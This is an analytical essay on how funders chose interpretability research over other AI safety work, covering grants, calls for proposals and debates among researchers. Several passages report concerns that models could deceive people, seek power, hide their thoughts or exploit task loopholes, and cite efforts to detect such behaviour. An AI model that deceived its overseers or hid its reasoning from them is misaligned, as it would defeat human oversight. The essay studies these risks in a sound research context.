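Anyone could apply to Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment*, with or without a university post. It set a normal limit of $1 million over two years and asked for a CV, a budget and a project description of two to five pages. Of these, only the CV covered an applicant's publications. The description had to set out the steps of the project, the result the applicant hoped for, and how that result would reduce the risk of AI systems taking power from people. Bergal and Beckstead told applicants to spend most of the space on the steps and the result, but warned that they would examine the safety argument critically. They planned to reject some proposals in a first stage, then ask the remaining applicants further questions or interview them.

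Open Philanthropy dated the awards April 2022, but published totals for them differ. An early version of Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* gives $14,459,002, a version updated in March 2024 gives $15,700,072, and Good Ventures' page of the same name, updated in May 2025, gives $16,604,737.

The totals probably rose because Open Philanthropy added later awards to the original entry. Surya Ganguli of Stanford and two other academics first appear in the 2024 version, and Yonatan Belinkov of the Technion in Israel first appears in the 2025 version. If Belinkov's award was the only change in 2025, it was worth about $905,000, under the $1 million limit.

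None of the three versions lists amounts for individuals or topics, so the total for interpretability is unknown. Six of the 24 people in the early version were interpretability researchers. If all 24 had received equal amounts, those six would have received about $3.6 million in total. Human feedback and truthful AI had more recipients, with seven each. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, whose off-switch game had turned an informal worry about AI into a theorem, received an award for research on truthful AI.

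All four directions involved experiments on trained networks, and researchers could publish the results at machine learning venues. Open Philanthropy had limited the round to deep learning, which excluded most conceptual alignment work from the start. The awards are therefore better evidence that the funder liked experimental research in general than that it preferred interpretability.

The early version also listed four people without an institution, two of whom, Monte MacDiarmid and Kevin Wang, were working on interpretability. Their names are missing from the later versions. Open Philanthropy may have stopped listing individuals, since both later versions say only that the recipients "include" those named. But someone who saw only the current page would conclude that every interpretability award went to an academic, although a third of those in the early version did not.

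### Five academics and their records

The five academics in the 2024 list had all published at leading conferences before the awards. David Bau of Northeastern University had created Network Dissection, the 2017 method that matched the channels of an image network with objects people had labelled. In February 2022, while Open Philanthropy was assessing proposals, he and colleagues including Belinkov released a study of where GPT models store facts, one of the questions Olah had listed as especially interesting for safety.

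Ruth Fong of Princeton was also known for interpretability. She and Andrea Vedaldi of Oxford had developed a way to find which part of a photograph a network relies on, by blurring regions until the network's confidence in its answer falls.

The other three were known for work in other fields. Eugene Belilovsky of Concordia University in Montreal had shown that researchers could train large image networks one layer at a time instead of all at once. Roger Grosse of the University of Toronto had helped invent K-FAC, a method for training networks in fewer steps. Ganguli came from theoretical physics and worked on theories of brains and neural networks. He had also co-written the 2015 paper that introduced diffusion models, which many image generators are based on.

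So three of the five came with little reputation in interpretability. If a publication record helped, it was mostly for good machine learning research, which suggests that the field drew at least as much prestige from outside as from interpretability papers.

The funder may also have valued these people for their future work. A professor who takes up a new topic brings students and can teach it for decades. Open Philanthropy had already used the Distill prize partly to meet capable researchers. In the same month as these awards, it committed about $1.84 million over five years to eleven doctoral researchers in machine learning, according to its *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2022 Class*. The fellowship supported promising people during their studies, whereas the 2021 call paid for particular projects.

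Open Philanthropy hasn't published how many people applied or who they were, so the list of winners is weak evidence that it favored credentials. Professors may have made up most of the applicants, since they are used to writing proposals with budgets and have students to do the work. If four in five of the good proposals came from professors, a funder who never looked at a CV would have chosen much the same list.

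### Bau's later grants

The 2021 call offered no renewals, but grantees who did outstanding work might be invited to apply for more funding. In November 2022, only seven months after Bau's April award, Open Philanthropy recommended another $562,128 over two years for his research on language models, and mentioned the earlier award. Grantees had to report every six months, so Open Philanthropy can have seen at most one progress report. It must have relied largely on Bau's other research, his plans or its own contact with him.

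Open Philanthropy's *Northeastern University — Mechanistic Interpretability Research* records a smaller grant of $116,072 in September 2023 to fund a postdoctoral position for Samuel Marks in Bau's laboratory. Marks later joined Anthropic and disputed Google DeepMind's conclusions about sparse autoencoders. In 2024 Open Philanthropy added $1,095,017 over two years. Each of the three entries mentions an earlier grant for research at Northeastern, and the three grants total about $1.77 million.

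The US National Science Foundation (NSF) made a much larger award, giving Northeastern $9 million for the National Deep Inference Fabric, a project led by Bau. Northeastern University announced the award in May 2024 in *NSF funds groundbreaking research project led by Northeastern to ‘democratize’ artificial intelligence*. The largest language models often have more than 100 billion parameters, and few universities have the computers to run them. The project runs such models on a shared national system and lets researchers elsewhere examine and change the models' internal activations.

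NSF presented the project mainly as science. NSF's director spoke of letting researchers look inside the "black box" of language models, and Bau called the source of their abilities "one of the most pressing mysteries facing scientists today". NSF also expected the project to benefit medicine, linguistics and the humanities, and to train students. The programme director added that it would help researchers find out what makes language models safe and secure. But NSF could have justified the grant without citing safety, and Potts hoped interpretability could win this kind of support by diversifying away from AI safety.

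According to HigherGov's *National Deep Inference Fabric for Large AI Systems*, a record of federal awards, NSF judged the proposal on its intellectual merit and broader impacts, the two criteria it applies to all proposals. Under both, NSF asks reviewers how well qualified the team is, so a researcher's track record counts openly. The HigherGov record also shows that NSF had formally committed $6,191,643 by the latest amendment, up from $1,609,400 at the start, so the $9 million was a planned total and not a single payment.

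Bau had received two years of private funding by the time NSF announced the award. The grants may have helped him win it, because they let his laboratory produce results and gain experience with large models, but NSF didn't mention them among its reasons.

### Other interpretability grants

Open Philanthropy continued to fund university researchers and people close to them. Good Ventures' *Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group — Interpretability Work* lists $737,000 over two years, awarded in September 2024 to a group led by Atticus Geiger. Geiger earned his doctorate in linguistics from Stanford in 2023 and later helped create the MIB benchmark. The money was for research, free course materials on mechanistic interpretability and a mentorship programme. Course materials and mentorship don't produce many conference papers, but a funder would pay for them if it thought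 the field had too few trained people.

Open Philanthropy also recommended $1 million over two years for Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas at Harvard, who were well known for their data visualization research, to study whether language models form internal representations of the user and of themselves. In April 2025 it recommended $743,500 for Potts's interpretability research, according to Longterm Wiki's *Stanford University — AI Interpretability Research*. Potts had just helped publish AxBench, in which sparse autoencoders did worse than simple prompting, but the funder evidently didn't count that result against him.

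These entries describe in a sentence or two what the money was for, but don't explain why Open Philanthropy chose the recipients. Two grants connected with Jessica Rumbelow, founder of the start-up Leap Labs, are more informative. ARM Fund's *Jessica Rumbelow* describes a grant of $195,000 in April 2023 to start an interpretability organisation. As part of the case for the grant, it mentions her "several publications in interpretability", her doctorate from the University of St Andrews and some interesting findings she had made with a colleague.

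By contrast, Open Philanthropy gave Leap Labs $230,000 "primarily based on the recommendation of an external technical advisor", according to the funder's note reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Leap Labs — Interpretability Research*. The advisor may have thought highly of Rumbelow's papers or known her research in some other way. The grant officers relied on the judgement of one trusted person, as they had in 2017 when a single reviewer's enthusiasm persuaded them to renew their support for MIRI. These are small grants, and two documented decisions are weak evidence of how funders decide in general.

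### The 2025 call

By 2025 Open Philanthropy had become more demanding about interpretability. In *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), it offered about $40 million over five months, with more available if the applications were good enough. Grants would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million. Applicants began with a 300-word statement, and Open Philanthropy invited those with strong ideas to send a full proposal.

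The call covered 21 research areas. Open Philanthropy marked eight as favourites and said it would set a high bar for three others. It admitted that the whole list was "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with". Of the seven areas that dealt with making models more transparent, the only favourite was the practical use of interpretability, for tasks such as steering a model or finding inputs that make it misbehave. Open Philanthropy wrote that real-world uses had "so far been limited" and that interpretability had rarely done better than methods that ignore a model's internals.

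In 2021, Olah asked for research that made general progress towards understanding networks, and suggested questions about deception and truth as a bonus. Four years later, the funder was most eager for research that helped with a realistic task.

The longer guide that Open Philanthropy published with the call links to hundreds of papers and forum posts. It describes Nanda and colleagues' study of addition as a concrete example of success in interpretability that many other studies had followed. Open Philanthropy wanted researchers to reverse engineer a wider range of small networks, partly because the field might be learning too much about the network in that study. The conference paper clearly influenced what Open Philanthropy wanted to fund, but the guide cites it for its findings and never mentions the conference.

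For research on finding features, Open Philanthropy's guide also told applicants to "avoid hill-climbing metrics", meaning small changes to an existing method that raise an established score. Such changes are one of the easiest ways to get a paper accepted. Open Philanthropy preferred methods that differed substantially from sparse autoencoders, and wanted applicants to compare them with existing methods on SAEBench where that made sense. It also asked for new benchmarks. A team with several conference papers on slightly better sparse autoencoders might therefore have had a weaker case than its publication list suggested.

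Open Philanthropy set a high bar for conceptual research. It said it wanted to fund work that helps people think more clearly about the risks of powerful AI, but called it "extremely challenging to reason well" about such questions. It advised applicants with more than one idea to avoid the areas with a high bar. This fits the view that funders prefer research they can assess, but the same bar applied to building more transparent kinds of model, an area of interpretability whose results would be easy to test. Open Philanthropy expected projects in that area to build a working language model of a reasonable size, so the obstacle there may have been the expense.

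The people assessing the proposals had backgrounds in the field. *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a MATS page recruiting junior grant officers, says that Jake Mendel had been a research scientist at Apollo Research and that Max Nadeau had done research on interpretability and on how reliably models handle unusual inputs. The guide to the 2025 call cites Mendel's own work on features. Officers like these can judge a paper themselves, so they need a conference's approval less than someone from outside the field would.

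The team still considered papers when hiring. The page lists co-authorship of relevant papers among the kinds of background it was looking for, along with work experience at a safety organisation and participation in mentoring programmes. The team made more than $150 million in grants in 2025, and it was hiring people who would help decide on later grants.

### Schmidt Sciences' pilot

In 2026 Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic research funder, invited proposals for a pilot programme on interpretability. It offered between $300,000 and $1 million per project, for one to three years, to researchers at universities, national laboratories and nonprofits. The projects had to help detect or prevent deceptive behaviour, which Schmidt Sciences defined as a contradiction between what a model says or does and what it internally represents as true or best. Under this definition, praising a user's business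 plan is deceptive if the model internally represents the plan as hopeless, but only a mistake if the model has misunderstood the plan.

Schmidt Sciences also required interpretability tools to do better than methods that don't use the model's weights. It wanted proof that understanding a model's internals gives an advantage, which the AxBench and DeepMind results had put in doubt. It excluded research on training sparse autoencoders unless the researchers also measured the effect on detecting or correcting deception. Conferences had accepted many papers of the kind it excluded. It would also fund negative results if they showed that ordinary retraining consistently works better.

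Schmidt Sciences' staff and outside reviewers were to judge each proposal on its fit with the research agenda, scientific quality, potential impact, feasibility, cost and the team's expertise. Reputation could affect the judgment of expertise, since reviewers would probably look at a team's papers, but a strong team with an irrelevant project would fail on the other criteria. Schmidt Sciences' earlier *AI Interpretability* described plans for a competition in which teams would try to detect deception without knowing in advance what to look for, and listed research papers among the expected outputs.

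Schmidt Sciences wrote that signs of meaningful progress "may unlock a significantly larger investment". Olah had a similar hope in 2021, that fully understanding one network would persuade society to spend more on the research, but Schmidt Sciences wanted to see a tool that catches a deceptive model. Proposals were due on 26 May 2026 and decisions that summer. Schmidt Sciences does not appear to have published a list of recipients by early December.

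### Criteria and inferences

The funders' written criteria have a lot in common, and none made conference papers a condition. In 2021, Open Philanthropy asked how a project would reduce the risk from AI and wanted rigorous explanations of narrow questions. In 2025, it looked for useful applications and realistic tests, and encouraged people new to AI safety to apply. Schmidt Sciences judged feasibility and scientific quality, while NSF judged intellectual merit and wider benefits.

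The influence of publications has to be inferred from evidence that varies in strength. The best evidence is the ARM Fund's write-up, because it names Rumbelow's publications. NSF's question about the team's qualifications is nearly as good, but NSF asks it in every field of science, so it can't explain why interpretability in particular did well. The academic posts of Open Philanthropy's recipients are weaker evidence, because outsiders don't know who else applied.

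Prestige is even harder to separate from competence. A grant officer who funds Grosse because K-FAC impressed her may be responding to his standing, or she may have correctly judged that someone who invented a good training method can also study what training does to a network. An outsider would see the same grant either way. To tell the two apart, a researcher would need to compare proposals of equal quality from famous and unknown applicants, and nobody has published such a comparison for AI safety.

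### Grant review in other sciences

Researchers have studied grant review in medicine, where proposals are numerous and results are easier to count. None of this work is about AI. For *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Kevin Boudreau and colleagues ran a real grant competition at a leading medical school as an experiment. They randomly assigned each of 142 researchers 15 of the 150 proposals, which produced 2,130 scores. They measured a proposal's novelty by counting the pairs of its medical keywords that had never appeared together in earlier publications.

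Evaluators gave lower scores to highly novel proposals and to proposals close to their own expertise. Boudreau and colleagues thought this pattern reflected the limits of human judgement when people assess new ideas, and concluded that neither random error nor evaluators protecting their own interests could explain it. For instance, an expert can see more of the faults in a proposal near her own field, and anyone may struggle to see the promise of an unfamiliar one.

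The penalty for novelty may help explain why interpretability did better than conceptual work. Interpretability was new in 2021, but its researchers used experiments and networks that any machine learning academic would recognise, while an argument about deceptive alignment looked unfamiliar in both subject and method. But if experts are harsher judges, interpretability researchers who became grant officers should be more critical of interpretability than outsiders are. The cautious tone of the 2025 call would fit that. These findings may not transfer to Open Philanthropy, though, because the medical evaluators were scoring proposals in a single competition, while its staff could interview applicants, consult advisors and choose the topics themselves.

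In *Big names or big ideas* (2015), Danielle Li and Leila Agha examined whether reviewers' scores predict success, using more than 130,000 research grants that the US National Institutes of Health funded between 1980 and 2008. A score one standard deviation worse (roughly the typical distance from the average) was associated with 7 percent fewer publications, 15 percent fewer citations and 14 percent fewer follow-on patents. The link remained after Li and Agha accounted for the applicant's earlier publications and grants, career stage and institution.

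The reviewers had therefore noticed something in the proposals that they could not have learned from a list of papers and employers. This counts against the view that panels only reward famous names. But Li and Agha could study only funded proposals, so their results don't show whether the panels were right to reject the others. They also measured success mainly by publications and citations, and well-known scientists may get more citations for work of the same quality.

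Good reviewers could probably also pick out the interpretability projects that will lead to more papers, and to papers that other researchers use, even among applicants with equal records. But Open Philanthropy funded interpretability to reduce the risk from advanced AI, and nobody has yet been able to check whether the projects reviewers score higher reduce that risk more.

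## Other explanations for the funding

Funders could have had good reasons to back interpretability that were unrelated to prestige. They may have believed it would make AI safer. Interpretability projects are also easy to define and quick to produce results, they teach skills that AI companies pay well for, and their findings may help those companies build better products. These explanations can all be true at once, so comparing them is useful mainly where they predict differences in who got money and when.

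### The safety case

In his part of the 2021 call, Olah based the case for interpretability on the danger of failures that nobody had thought to test for. Christiano soon added another reason in *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP*, pointing out that many proposals for training safe AI included interpretability. A developer might use it to find inputs that make a model behave badly, to keep a model from developing deceptive intentions, or to learn what a model knows so that people can judge its answers better. Christiano didn't know which of these plans would work, but so many of them needed interpretability that it seemed worth developing. He also expected that training a model not to show certain thoughts would teach it to hide them, but he thought interpretability would have given people a warning first.

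In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei makes the fullest argument from anyone who controls a budget. He argues that AI companies grow their models more than they design them, so they can't rule out that a model has learned to deceive people or seek power. Asking the model doesn't help, since a deceptive model would lie. Researchers have produced deception in somewhat artificial experiments, but nobody has caught a model "red-handed" in ordinary use, so people have only theoretical arguments, which some find compelling and others laughable. Amodei could sympathise with both groups. He thinks researchers could settle the dispute if they could see what a model was thinking, and might also be able to block jailbreaks systematically instead of discovering them one at a time.

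Amodei offered some evidence that this could work. One team at Anthropic had deliberately given a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in its task, and other teams had to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027.

The same essay also contains most of the rival explanations. Amodei told competitors that Anthropic would try to turn interpretability into a commercial advantage, especially in industries where customers need reasons for a decision. The law requires lenders to explain mortgage decisions, for example, which keeps opaque models out of that business. He also recommended the field to academics because it resembles basic science and they can do much of it without enormous computers. The essay doesn't show how much each reason contributed to Anthropic's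 spending, and Amodei may not know.

Funders' actions are better evidence of their motives than their arguments are. Funders acting on the safety case should have become more cautious when interpretability did less well in practice than they had hoped, however many papers the field was producing, whereas funders responding to papers should have become keener. Conferences accepted about twice as many papers on mechanistic interpretability in 2024 as in 2023. Yet in its 2025 call, Open Philanthropy favoured only practical work and complained that real-world uses were limited. This counts against the view that publications alone attracted the money. Open Philanthropy may also have thought that a bigger field needed its help less, but that too would be a judgement about what a grant would achieve.

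### Clear projects and quick answers

People debated the remaining explanations in 2024 in the comments on *A rocket interpretability analogy*, the LessWrong post that had prompted the remark about searching under the light. The post compares interpretability to the American space programme, which took 4.4 percent of the federal budget at its peak. A rocket that can land on a chosen part of the moon is much like one that can hit a Soviet city, so the government had a military reason to pay for an inspiring project. The post suggests that idealistic interpretability researchers may similarly be building tools that companies will use to make their models more powerful.

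Several commenters thought this explanation was unnecessarily suspicious. One of them, who often complains that the field looks for answers where it is easiest to look, argued that interpretability is popular because a researcher can define a project clearly, make progress on it and soon find out whether an idea was right. The commenter said most other research that might help to align very capable AI offers none of this, and called working on it "utterly soul grinding". Another commenter, who had spoken to a fair number of people joining the field, said they found interpretability easier to understand than the alternatives, and that an academic who hadn't thought much about alignment found it less weird.

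If this explanation is right, interpretability should be popular even where nobody expects to publish. Some figures in Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023) fit this prediction. Segerie, who taught courses on AI safety, reported that interpretability hackathons run by the nonprofit Apart Research drew about three times as many participants as its other hackathons. At ARENA, a course that teaches engineering skills to people entering AI safety, 14 of the 16 final projects in June 2023 were on interpretability. People rarely get a conference paper out of a hackathon, so something other than publication must have attracted most of the participants.

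The person who had run that round of ARENA objected to the second figure. The projects were meant to give students practice in engineering and group work, and many chose interpretability because they had spent a lot of time around people who did it, so the preference looks partly social. *A rocket interpretability analogy* adds in a footnote that people copy those who are visibly doing well. Interpretability researchers have wealth, confidence and a growing group of colleagues, which the older kind of alignment researcher, working on careful philosophy and mathematics, mostly lacks. Copying them is still a response to prestige, but prestige among friends and colleagues instead of reviewers.

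These figures describe what researchers wanted to do. Funders can only choose among the people who apply, but the figures don't show whether funders themselves valued quick feedback. Quick feedback is also hard to separate from publishability, because a project with a clear question and a checkable answer is both pleasant to work on and easy to review. An exception would be work such as Christiano's proposal to finish the curve detector experiment, which would give a researcher a definite answer but perhaps little credit. Nobody seems to have counted how many grants paid for work of that kind.

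### Training and recruitment

Another commenter on the rocket post thought the main commercial incentive was to train people, because interpretability prepares them for ordinary machine learning jobs better than other alignment research does. Young researchers can therefore take it up without much risk to their careers. Companies already know how to assess it, and some of the people they hire may later move to making models more capable. The post's writer later credited commenters with adding these points to the argument.

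A sceptic in the discussion thought it quite likely that many individuals enter interpretability to build their skills, but much less likely that Google DeepMind supported Nanda's mentoring of newcomers, or its other interpretability hiring, in order to find staff for other teams. The sceptic found that motive plausible for junior positions at Anthropic. The first commenter replied that Google DeepMind would be less happy to let employees spend time on mentoring if the results were "substantially less well-respected by the ML crowd". On this view, the training explanation depends partly on prestige, because the respect of other machine learning researchers makes the training valuable to an employer.

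Nobody in the exchange gave figures on where trainees ended up working, the obvious way to test the claim. A foundation concerned with safety would also see training differently from a company, because it would count a trainee who leaves to make models more powerful as a loss. But foundations do pay for training, as Open Philanthropy did in its grant to Geiger's group.

Segerie gave a different reason for teaching the subject. He reviewed about twenty arguments for how interpretability might reduce the risk from AI, rejected most of them, and concluded that its best use so far had been outreach. Technically minded students found it fascinating. One study trained a network only on lists of moves from the board game Othello and found that the network kept track of the board. This result helps persuade people that such models do more than repeat their training text. He compared interpretability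 to a honeypot, and thought that most of the people it attracted should then work on something else.

In a later review of his post, Segerie still leaned towards this view, but with more doubts. Even his rough introductions to interpretability had got more of a response from students than carefully prepared sessions on the dangers of AI, so he now taught interpretability early in his courses. If funders agreed, they would have had a reason to pay for attractive and respected research without expecting it to make any model safer. The closest documented case is Open Philanthropy's contribution to the Distill prize, which it hoped would help it meet capable researchers. That grant was tiny, and neither the 2021 call nor the 2025 call lists recruitment as a reason for funding interpretability.

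### Better products

The rocket post favours the explanation that companies pay for interpretability because it helps them build better models. Its main evidence is a passage by the designers of Hyena, a kind of language model that needs less computation than a transformer to process long texts. They wrote that simple principles and tests from mechanistic interpretability might lead to efficient large models.

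The commenter who had praised quick feedback doubted that interpretability had yet made any major difference to what models can do, and warned against trusting a paper's own account of the technique it introduces. Someone else answered that Olah's work had shaped how many people think about neural networks, much as a good linear algebra textbook improves later research even though its influence can't be seen in any one result. The reply was that such widespread benefits usually go unrewarded because no single company can capture them. So even if Olah's work did improve everyone's models, that wouldn't explain why one company paid for it.

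Companies that cared mainly about products would also have better things to fund. The same commenter guessed that the heads of AI companies find interpretability far more appealing than "weird philosophy" but far less appealing than training models on human feedback, which makes chatbots more useful right away. Segerie had feared that interpretability would speed up the development of dangerous AI, but in his review he concluded that he had probably been wrong, since it had done little to make models more capable and seemed better suited to removing abilities than adding them.

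Some companies expect to make money from interpretability. Goodfire's *Intentional Design* describes AI development as expensive guesswork, in which engineers train a model, test it, change something and train it again. The company wants to use interpretability to steer training as it happens, as a thermostat adjusts the heating. Goodfire sells interpretability, so this is evidence of what it hopes to offer, not that the method works. Still, that hope could well attract investors with no interest in AI safety.

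Commenters who knew about rockets disputed the analogy as well. Less than half of Apollo's budget went to launch vehicles, and the spacecraft, which cost a similar amount, were not much use for missiles. NASA also tended to adapt existing military rockets, so military work mostly helped the space program rather than the reverse. One commenter thought the government had mainly wanted to convince neutral countries that the American system was superior. If so, the moon landings are a better example of funding for prestige than of funding for military technology.

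The product explanation should fit companies best, and it can't account for Open Philanthropy, which had no models to sell. For Anthropic, it is hard to test from outside. Anthropic released tools for tracing circuits, while a company that expected a large commercial advantage might have kept its methods secret, but publishing also attracts staff and customers. Anthropic had funded interpretability for about four years when Amodei wrote of trying to apply it commercially, so products were probably not the main reason at the start.

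### Looking where the light is

Critics who compare interpretability to searching under a streetlight accept that it is easier to do and to recognise than other alignment research, but object that people chose it for that reason. One commenter who made this comparison observed that alignment researchers will describe an overcomplicated plan for making AI safe, remark that it would work much better with great interpretability tools, and then go back to the plan. Everyone can therefore agree that better interpretability is progress without having to explain how it would solve the problem.

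Christiano had noticed the same thing in 2021 but counted it in the field's favour. Funding the part those plans share makes sense if interpretability tools will become good enough to support them. If the tools will always be unreliable where it matters most, funding them lets everyone postpone the hard part.

Segerie argued that the practical reasons for interpretability research were nowhere near good enough, because an easier method would serve almost any purpose without examining a model's internals. He focused particularly on detecting deception, the purpose many researchers cared about most. Even a complete list of a model's features would not settle whether it was dangerous, because a feature that responds to guns may only mean that the model can recognise them. A model might also never plan to deceive anyone until it met a situation where deception was useful to it. He added that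 researchers had mostly used interpretability to explain surprises such as grokking after other people had found them, and had not predicted any.

Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, argued in the comments that nobody can foresee the uses of a breakthrough, giving electricity and Galileo's astronomy as examples. A reader of Google DeepMind's plans later made the same point using Newton and Darwin. Ngo thought interpretability was the best available route to a principled understanding of neural networks, and that this was enough to recommend it. He conceded that too many junior researchers were probably choosing it.

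Segerie answered that Ngo's argument "proves too much", since people could use it to defend any basic research, and that the only way to compare research programmes was to examine the difficulties each one faced. Ngo replied that Segerie had listed alternatives without showing that they were valuable. Ngo believed that so many people worked on interpretability mainly because they saw nothing else as promising. Evan Hubinger, whom Segerie had quoted on the difficulty of detecting deception with interpretability, said he thought the other methods were even harder.

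Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind took a position in between. He saw interpretability as a bet that researchers would create new tools for use in other alignment methods. In a debate between two AI systems, for example, one system might be able to point to what its opponent was thinking about. He was losing enthusiasm for studies that trace one circuit for one simple task by hand. He preferred to try the tools on practical problems, where a researcher who doesn't understand the model will visibly fail.

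Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, thought reverse engineering would need to explain a randomly chosen part of a model well enough to account for 90 percent of what training had put into it. He thought the Circuits researchers' handwritten curve detectors, which recovered about half of the lost performance, probably fell well below 10 percent on that measure, because each further improvement in a model takes much more training than the last. He estimated that even a successful explanation of a model with a trillion parameters would be 100 million words or longer. In the debate *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, the sceptical side also held that the research was far from useful, but acknowledged that it is hard to be confident a new field won't work.

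A funder who accepts Ngo's argument still has to choose among kinds of basic research and accept a payoff that nobody can describe. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 post defending ambitious interpretability, admits that it is hard to persuade people to accept such a payoff when they expect dangerous AI soon. In practice, the funder is likely to judge by who is doing the research, or by whether their results so far look like good science. If funders did back interpretability for Ngo's reason, reputation probably helped them decide to do so.

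Some practitioners agree that the balance is wrong. In a 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Nanda discussed why mechanistic interpretability is probably too popular compared with other alignment research, though he thought it still needed people.

### The case of adversarial robustness

An adversarial example is an input altered to make a network get it wrong, such as a photograph with changes too small for a person to notice. By the early 2020s hundreds of researchers, possibly thousands, had worked on adversarial robustness, which aims to build networks that resist such attacks. They had public leaderboards and could quickly find out whether a defence worked, but progress was slow. In early 2023 the best networks still got fewer than half of the photographs right on a standard test with barely visible changes. There was also a safety argument for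 the work, because a model that almost always behaves well may still do something terrible on a rare input.

Comparing robustness with interpretability therefore tests whether funders treated two publishable subjects alike. Robustness was not among the four headings of *Open Philanthropy 2021 AI Alignment RFP*, but Open Philanthropy supported it separately. In 2021 it made a series of grants for robustness research to academics, including Dawn Song at Berkeley and Aleksander Mądry at MIT, and adversarial machine learning was the first group of topics in its 2025 call. Nearly all the explanations predict this support, so it doesn't help us choose between them, because robustness had respected papers, clear projects, commercial uses and a plausible link to safety.

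Computer vision papers on radiance fields, a subject with no link to safety, had the highest acceptance rate of any area at ICLR, but no AI safety funder appears to have built a programme around them. So a subject needed a safety argument before its papers could help it win money from these funders. MIRI's early grants suggest that a safety argument with few respected papers behind it could still bring in money, though MIRI received only a third of the yearly sum under discussion, after a long and sceptical review.

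### Redwood Research leaves interpretability

Redwood Research is a useful case because it worked on both subjects. Open Philanthropy gave it about $10 million in 2021, when it was new and had little to show beyond its founders' reputation, and a similar amount in 2022. Roughly a third of the money went on an office that Redwood ran for people at several organisations.

Redwood began with adversarial training, in which researchers search for inputs that make a model fail and then train the model on them. In *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Filan (2022) interviewed one of the researchers about doing this when no computer program can determine what counts as a failure. As an artificial example, the team trained a classifier to detect passages of fiction in which somebody gets hurt. According to Segerie, it let such passages through only about 0.003 percent of the time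 on ordinary text. But people using software tools still needed only 26 minutes on average to find a passage it missed, up from 13 minutes before the adversarial training. The researchers had hoped to make failures far harder to find and said they had fallen well short, but NeurIPS still accepted the paper.

The team then turned to interpretability and produced the Mary and John study. It also developed causal scrubbing, which tests an explanation of a model's behavior by replacing the activations that the explanation treats as irrelevant with activations from other inputs. If the explanation is right, the model should do about as well as before. For a two-layer model that continues repeated text, the researchers had to refine their explanation four times to recover 86 percent of the performance, and they did not expect to find an explanation that a person could fully understand. In the winter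 of 2022 to 2023, Redwood brought in dozens of junior researchers to apply its methods. Within months it was moving away from interpretability, just as ICLR was publishing Redwood's best-known paper.

An organisation that wanted publications would probably not have left interpretability at that point. Segerie suspected that Redwood had stopped because other methods did the same jobs better, and Greenblatt's low estimate of how much the field had explained is consistent with this. Neither is an official account, and Redwood changed direction more than once in those years, so the move may have had as much to do with its being a young organisation as with interpretability. Still, it is some evidence that safety-minded researchers dropped interpretability when they stopped believing it would help.

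Redwood's funding also came before its papers. In its first two years, conferences accepted only two of its papers, it left much of its other research unpublished, and it wrote mainly for people already interested in AI safety. Open Philanthropy hardly needed papers to judge Redwood, because one of the funder's two chief executives sat on Redwood's board and many of the funder's staff worked in the office that Redwood ran. When Redwood launched, Christiano and Open Philanthropy's Ajeya Cotra publicly vouched for the team.

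Conference papers explain almost none of Redwood's early funding, but its founders' standing among people the funder trusted may explain a good deal of it. Academics such as Bau and Grosse, by contrast, had strong publication records before they applied. Both kinds of recipient had a reputation with the funder, but these cases can't show whether that reputation swayed grant officers who already believed the safety case or helped convince them of it.
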